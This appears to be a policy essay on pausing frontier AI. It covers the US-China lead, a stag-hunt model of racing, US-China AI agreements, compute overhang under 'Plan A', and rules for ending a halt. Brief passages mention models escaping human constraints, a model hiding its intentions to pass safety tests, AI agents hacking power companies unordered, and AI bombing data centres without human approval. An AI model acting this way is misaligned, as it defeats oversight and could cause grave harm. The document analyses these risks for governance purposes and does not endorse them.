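Opponents of a pause often say it would let China take the lead, because a law that slowed every American company would not bind Chinese ones. How soon that could happen depends on how far behind Chinese developers are and how fast they could progress without new American models to learn from.

### How long the American lead would last

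In August the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China in raw capabilities by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead suggests because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

The two estimates imply that Chinese developers working alone would move at one-third to two-thirds of the American speed. At the full American speed, they would catch up in four to eight months instead of twelve. The group gives no calculation for the twelve-month estimate, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

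Independent estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models are hard to find. The Chinese commentator 周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, writes that the gap is narrowing but doesn't estimate it in months. He cites a comparison of 189 models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which ranked Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July, fourth overall and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. He also reports that GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 on one test of finding software flaws. Since Mythos 5 came out in June and GLM-5.3 by September, the gap in that skill may be about three months or less. But these comparisons leave out the models that American companies keep for internal use, so the overall gap is probably wider than the results suggest.

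### Would China slow down too?

During an American pause, Chinese companies could still distill the American models already on sale, but they would gain less from it over time. Today they can learn from models that are stronger than the one they are trying to match. During a pause, the best model they could learn from would stay the same, and it would help them less as they approached its level.

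The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to stop a determined government from stealing their AI, so China might get superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. If the United States slowed down and used the time to improve security, it might have a larger lead over China once AI became superhuman.

Officials could test Chinese models to check whether a pause was slowing China. Suppose American companies are six months ahead when they stop. If China needs a year to close the gap, its models should still be about four and a half months behind after three months. If they are only three months behind, China has been advancing as fast as American companies were before the pause, and will catch up in another three months. The tests would have to be private, and even then officials would miss any model that a Chinese company kept to itself.

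The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States speed up again if China is about to take the lead. But a frontier training run takes weeks or months, so the government would have to decide while American models were still ahead. The group thinks slowing development domestically can gain a year or so at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades.

Even an agreement with China would leave smaller rivals. Carlsmith calculates that if the leaders stopped advancing and algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' compute could match them in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. He expects research to slow during a pause, which would make catching up take longer, but AI that can do research might shorten the time.

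### When holding back is the better choice

Carlsmith gives an example in which a country's decision to race depends on what its rival does, though many people assume that each country will race regardless. In the example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if the country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

The best choice also depends on how much you value the futures in which people survive. Carlsmith gives no figures for this, so suppose a world led by your country is worth 100, a world led by the rival is worth 40, one in between is worth 70, and extinction is worth 0. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the average result for your country.

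| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 63 | 16 |
| You rush | 50 | 33 |

If the rival holds back, you should too, because a 90 percent chance of a world worth 70 is better than a 50 percent chance of one worth 100. But if the rival rushes, you should rush too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each will chase a hare instead if he expects the other to leave.

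In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, rushing is better whatever the other side does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with a nuclear arms race in which building weapons costs 1, and a country that builds them first can take 2 from its rival. A country that builds gains 1 instead of 0 if its rival doesn't build, and loses 1 instead of 2 if its rival does. The example leaves out any danger to the builder from its own weapons, which is the main danger in Carlsmith's.

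Some beliefs turn the stag hunt back into a race:

- **The risk is low.** If you think rushing alone carries a risk below 37 percent, and the other figures stay the same, you should rush even if the rival holds back.
- **Winning matters more.** The same is true if you value the world in between at less than about 56.
- **The rival will cheat.** With the original figures, you need to be at least 57 percent confident that the rival will hold back before you should do so yourself.

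The third belief can be self-fulfilling, since a country that expects cheating will rush, which gives its rival a reason to rush too. Inspections would help, and so would reducing the harm to a country whose rival cheats. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists low exposure to this harm among five factors that make cooperation more likely. The others are high trust, large shared gains, little advantage from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. If your country could detect cheating early and restart quickly, and this raised the 16 in the table to 25, you would need to be only 38 percent confident.

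The case for restraint is stronger if two hurried projects could each cause extinction independently. Both rushing would then leave a 20 percent chance of survival. That is worth about 14, slightly less than holding back while the rival rushes.

Some influential people in China seem to hold beliefs that favour a race. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the risks that Americans were debating, and said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace".

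Others are closer to Carlsmith's view. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) that it is "better to slow down a bit" than to risk irreversible harm. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that worry American researchers. So China may be open to an agreement, but it would probably need convincing that the United States would slow down too.

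### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. They also created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "super intelligence". President Trump prefers that term for AI in general, so an incident doesn't have to involve superhuman AI.

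Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would use their dialogue to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to keep competing.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication about safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump opposed global AI regulation the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

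The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

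Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). 青原 warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, although some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

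The essay doesn't call for a slowdown. It also blames unilateral export controls for damaging the trust countries would need to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessments. 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a digest of the recommendations, suggests starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health monitoring. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls. That may be possible, but Chinese negotiators will presumably ask for the controls to be lifted.

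Neither the September agreement nor the essay commits anyone to delay a model, limit training or chips, or admit inspectors. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if many American AI agents broke into Chinese power companies, American officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack, though Chinese officials might not believe them.

### Chips that pile up during a halt

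The other common objection is that a halt could be followed by a dangerously large jump in the scale of training. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips when a two-year halt on training begins, and keeps buying more to serve its customers. If the number of chips doubles every year, it will have 400,000 when the halt ends. If training methods also become three times as efficient each year, each chip will be nine times as useful for training. The first training run after the halt could then be equivalent to one 36 times as large as the last run before it.

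This is the overhang that Calero worries about. Without a halt, the company would probably have reached the same point through several models, and safety researchers could have studied each one. After the halt, researchers might go straight from a familiar model to a far more capable one.

In this example, the overhang uses up some of the time the halt gained and makes the next stage faster, but dangerous AI still arrives no sooner than it would have under continuous development. A halt that also limited chip purchases and research would leave a smaller overhang but be harder to enforce.

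### Plan A and the "dry tinder" problem

The problem is much bigger in a long halt. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project imagines a deal between the United States and China that pauses progress in AI software around 2030, just before AI can rapidly improve itself. The two countries would keep building chips, which would let developers run very large models whose reasoning people can read. These models are probably safer than smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can follow.

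Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares slowing AI development while compute keeps growing to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wood. Under Plan A, the world's AI compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

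| Deal collapses in | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times faster | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times faster | About 15 hours |

Unused algorithms would accumulate too. Companies could research new ones as long as they published them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could immediately start using all the forbidden algorithms. More countries and companies would also acquire enough chips to try, and each might be tempted to move first for fear that another would have superintelligence within a week.

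How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If uncontrolled development were 99 percent likely to cause extinction, a faster intelligence explosion after a failed deal could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were 10 percent and a chip shortage would have prevented an explosion, the stored compute could greatly increase the danger.

#### Making the chips destructible

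The AI Futures Project anticipated this problem and proposed "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either side broke the deal, the other could stop the messages and bomb the data centres.

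Forethought sees three difficulties. Inspectors would have to detect a violation within hours, because the intelligence explosion might be over in days. The other side would have to destroy the data centres just as quickly, before the violator could defend them or copy its models elsewhere. The other side's leaders would also have to be willing to carry out such an attack.

The last difficulty looks the most serious. The fear of retaliation that discourages both sides from attacking in a nuclear standoff would discourage a country from enforcing Plan A, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. To keep the violator from soon rebuilding, it would also have to destroy the violator's chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

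China would have another reason to hesitate. By 2040 it would have about half as much compute as the United States, but both countries would also keep some older chips in protected storage. If all the compute outside storage were destroyed, China would have only a tenth as much as the United States.

Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also let AI systems use weapons on their own, which conflicts with the plan's aim of keeping AI under control. It would also contradict what Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen.

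#### Growing software instead of hardware

Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, which is to ban new chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. Far less compute would then accumulate, but better software may be harder to understand than bigger models, and it leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but prefers this one because governments could add chips later, while persuading them to destroy existing chips would be much harder.

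Despite these criticisms, Forethought remains sympathetic to Plan A. The AI Futures Project considers compute destruction less important for a domestic pause, which would be much shorter. But by the same estimate, if a company's chips doubled during even a one-year pause just before an intelligence explosion, the explosion would be about 1.6 times as fast. One that would have taken twelve months would take a little over seven. It would still end about seven months later than without the pause, but people would have nearly five months less to deal with the most dangerous stage.

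### Three ways to end a halt

The rule for ending a halt therefore matters almost as much as the halt itself.

| Ending | Who decides when | What happens to the stored chips | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Lawmakers, in advance | Companies can use them all at once | The safety work isn't finished |
| A safety condition | Whoever judges the evidence | Companies can use them all at once, unless the rule says otherwise | Nobody can meet the condition, or the judge is too lenient |
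| Gradual lifting | A regulator, at each step | Companies get to use them in stages | Companies push for each step before the evidence is ready |

If a pause ends on a fixed date, companies can prepare their data and designs in advance and start training as soon as it ends. Rivals also know how long they have to catch up. Ending the pause when a safety condition is met avoids both problems, but this needs a standard that someone can meet. Carlsmith warns against demanding a formal proof of safety, and would let the standard change if unapproved projects were catching up.

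Lifting the restrictions gradually deals with the overhang best. In the earlier example, a regulator could let the company train on 100,000 of its 400,000 chips for the first six months, 200,000 for the next six, and all of them after that. Researchers would examine the new models before each increase. This requires a competent regulator and good tests throughout, but it fits Carlsmith's plan to reapply the rules at each new level of capability.

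A domestic halt also needs a rule for ending it if a rival is about to take the lead. Congress could base that rule on a measured gap, such as Chinese models coming within three months of American ones. Without such a rule, a president might end the halt at the first alarming news report, or refuse to end it until it was too late.

### Could a temporary halt become permanent?

Temporary halts on other technologies have sometimes become permanent. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on extending the lives of its nuclear reactors. It then decided to phase out nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 2023. But some halts end. The US government paused funding in 2014 for certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous and lifted the pause three years later.

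A halt on AI could easily last longer than planned. A model that hides its intentions might pass every test, so officials could always find a reason to wait. People who oppose AI for other reasons, such as job losses, would want to keep the halt even after the safety research had succeeded. If the supply of chips kept growing, ending the halt would look more dangerous every year.

A pause would be under strong pressure to end, because companies would lose a great deal of money, governments change, and some country would always be tempted to leave the agreement. Carlsmith thinks it would be a serious mistake never to build superintelligence, and he doubts that anyone could enforce a decision not to. He expects a halt of several decades to be very hard to sustain, so he wants researchers to use whatever time a pause gives them.

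A pause that collapses could be as bad as one that becomes permanent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within two months exploded the largest bomb ever tested, so its scientists had evidently kept designing bombs while testing was stopped.

The greater danger depends on the kind of halt. An American halt is unlikely to become permanent, because Chinese developers would catch up in about a year and the pressure to resume would be enormous. A treaty that included China would remove much of that pressure, so the sunset clauses that Carlsmith suggests would be more important. Regular renewal votes would make it harder for a halt to continue through inertia, but they would also give every government a chance to leave.

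### How access restrictions end

Ending an access restriction usually causes less disruption than ending a pause, because the developer can keep training throughout. A government can withdraw the restriction, as Lutnick did in June. A rival can also end it in practice by releasing a similar model, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3, in which case neither the US government nor Anthropic chooses the date.

If an access restriction works, it becomes safer to end as defenders repair more flaws, whereas a halt on training can become more dangerous to end over time.

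An access restriction can cause a sudden jump in publicly available capabilities when it ends. If a company finishes a stronger model every three months and keeps each one from the public for a year, outsiders will be about four generations behind. Ending the restriction all at once would expose them to four generations of new capabilities on the same day. Releasing the models in order, a few weeks apart, would give people time to adjust, unless a rival released a comparable open-weight model first.
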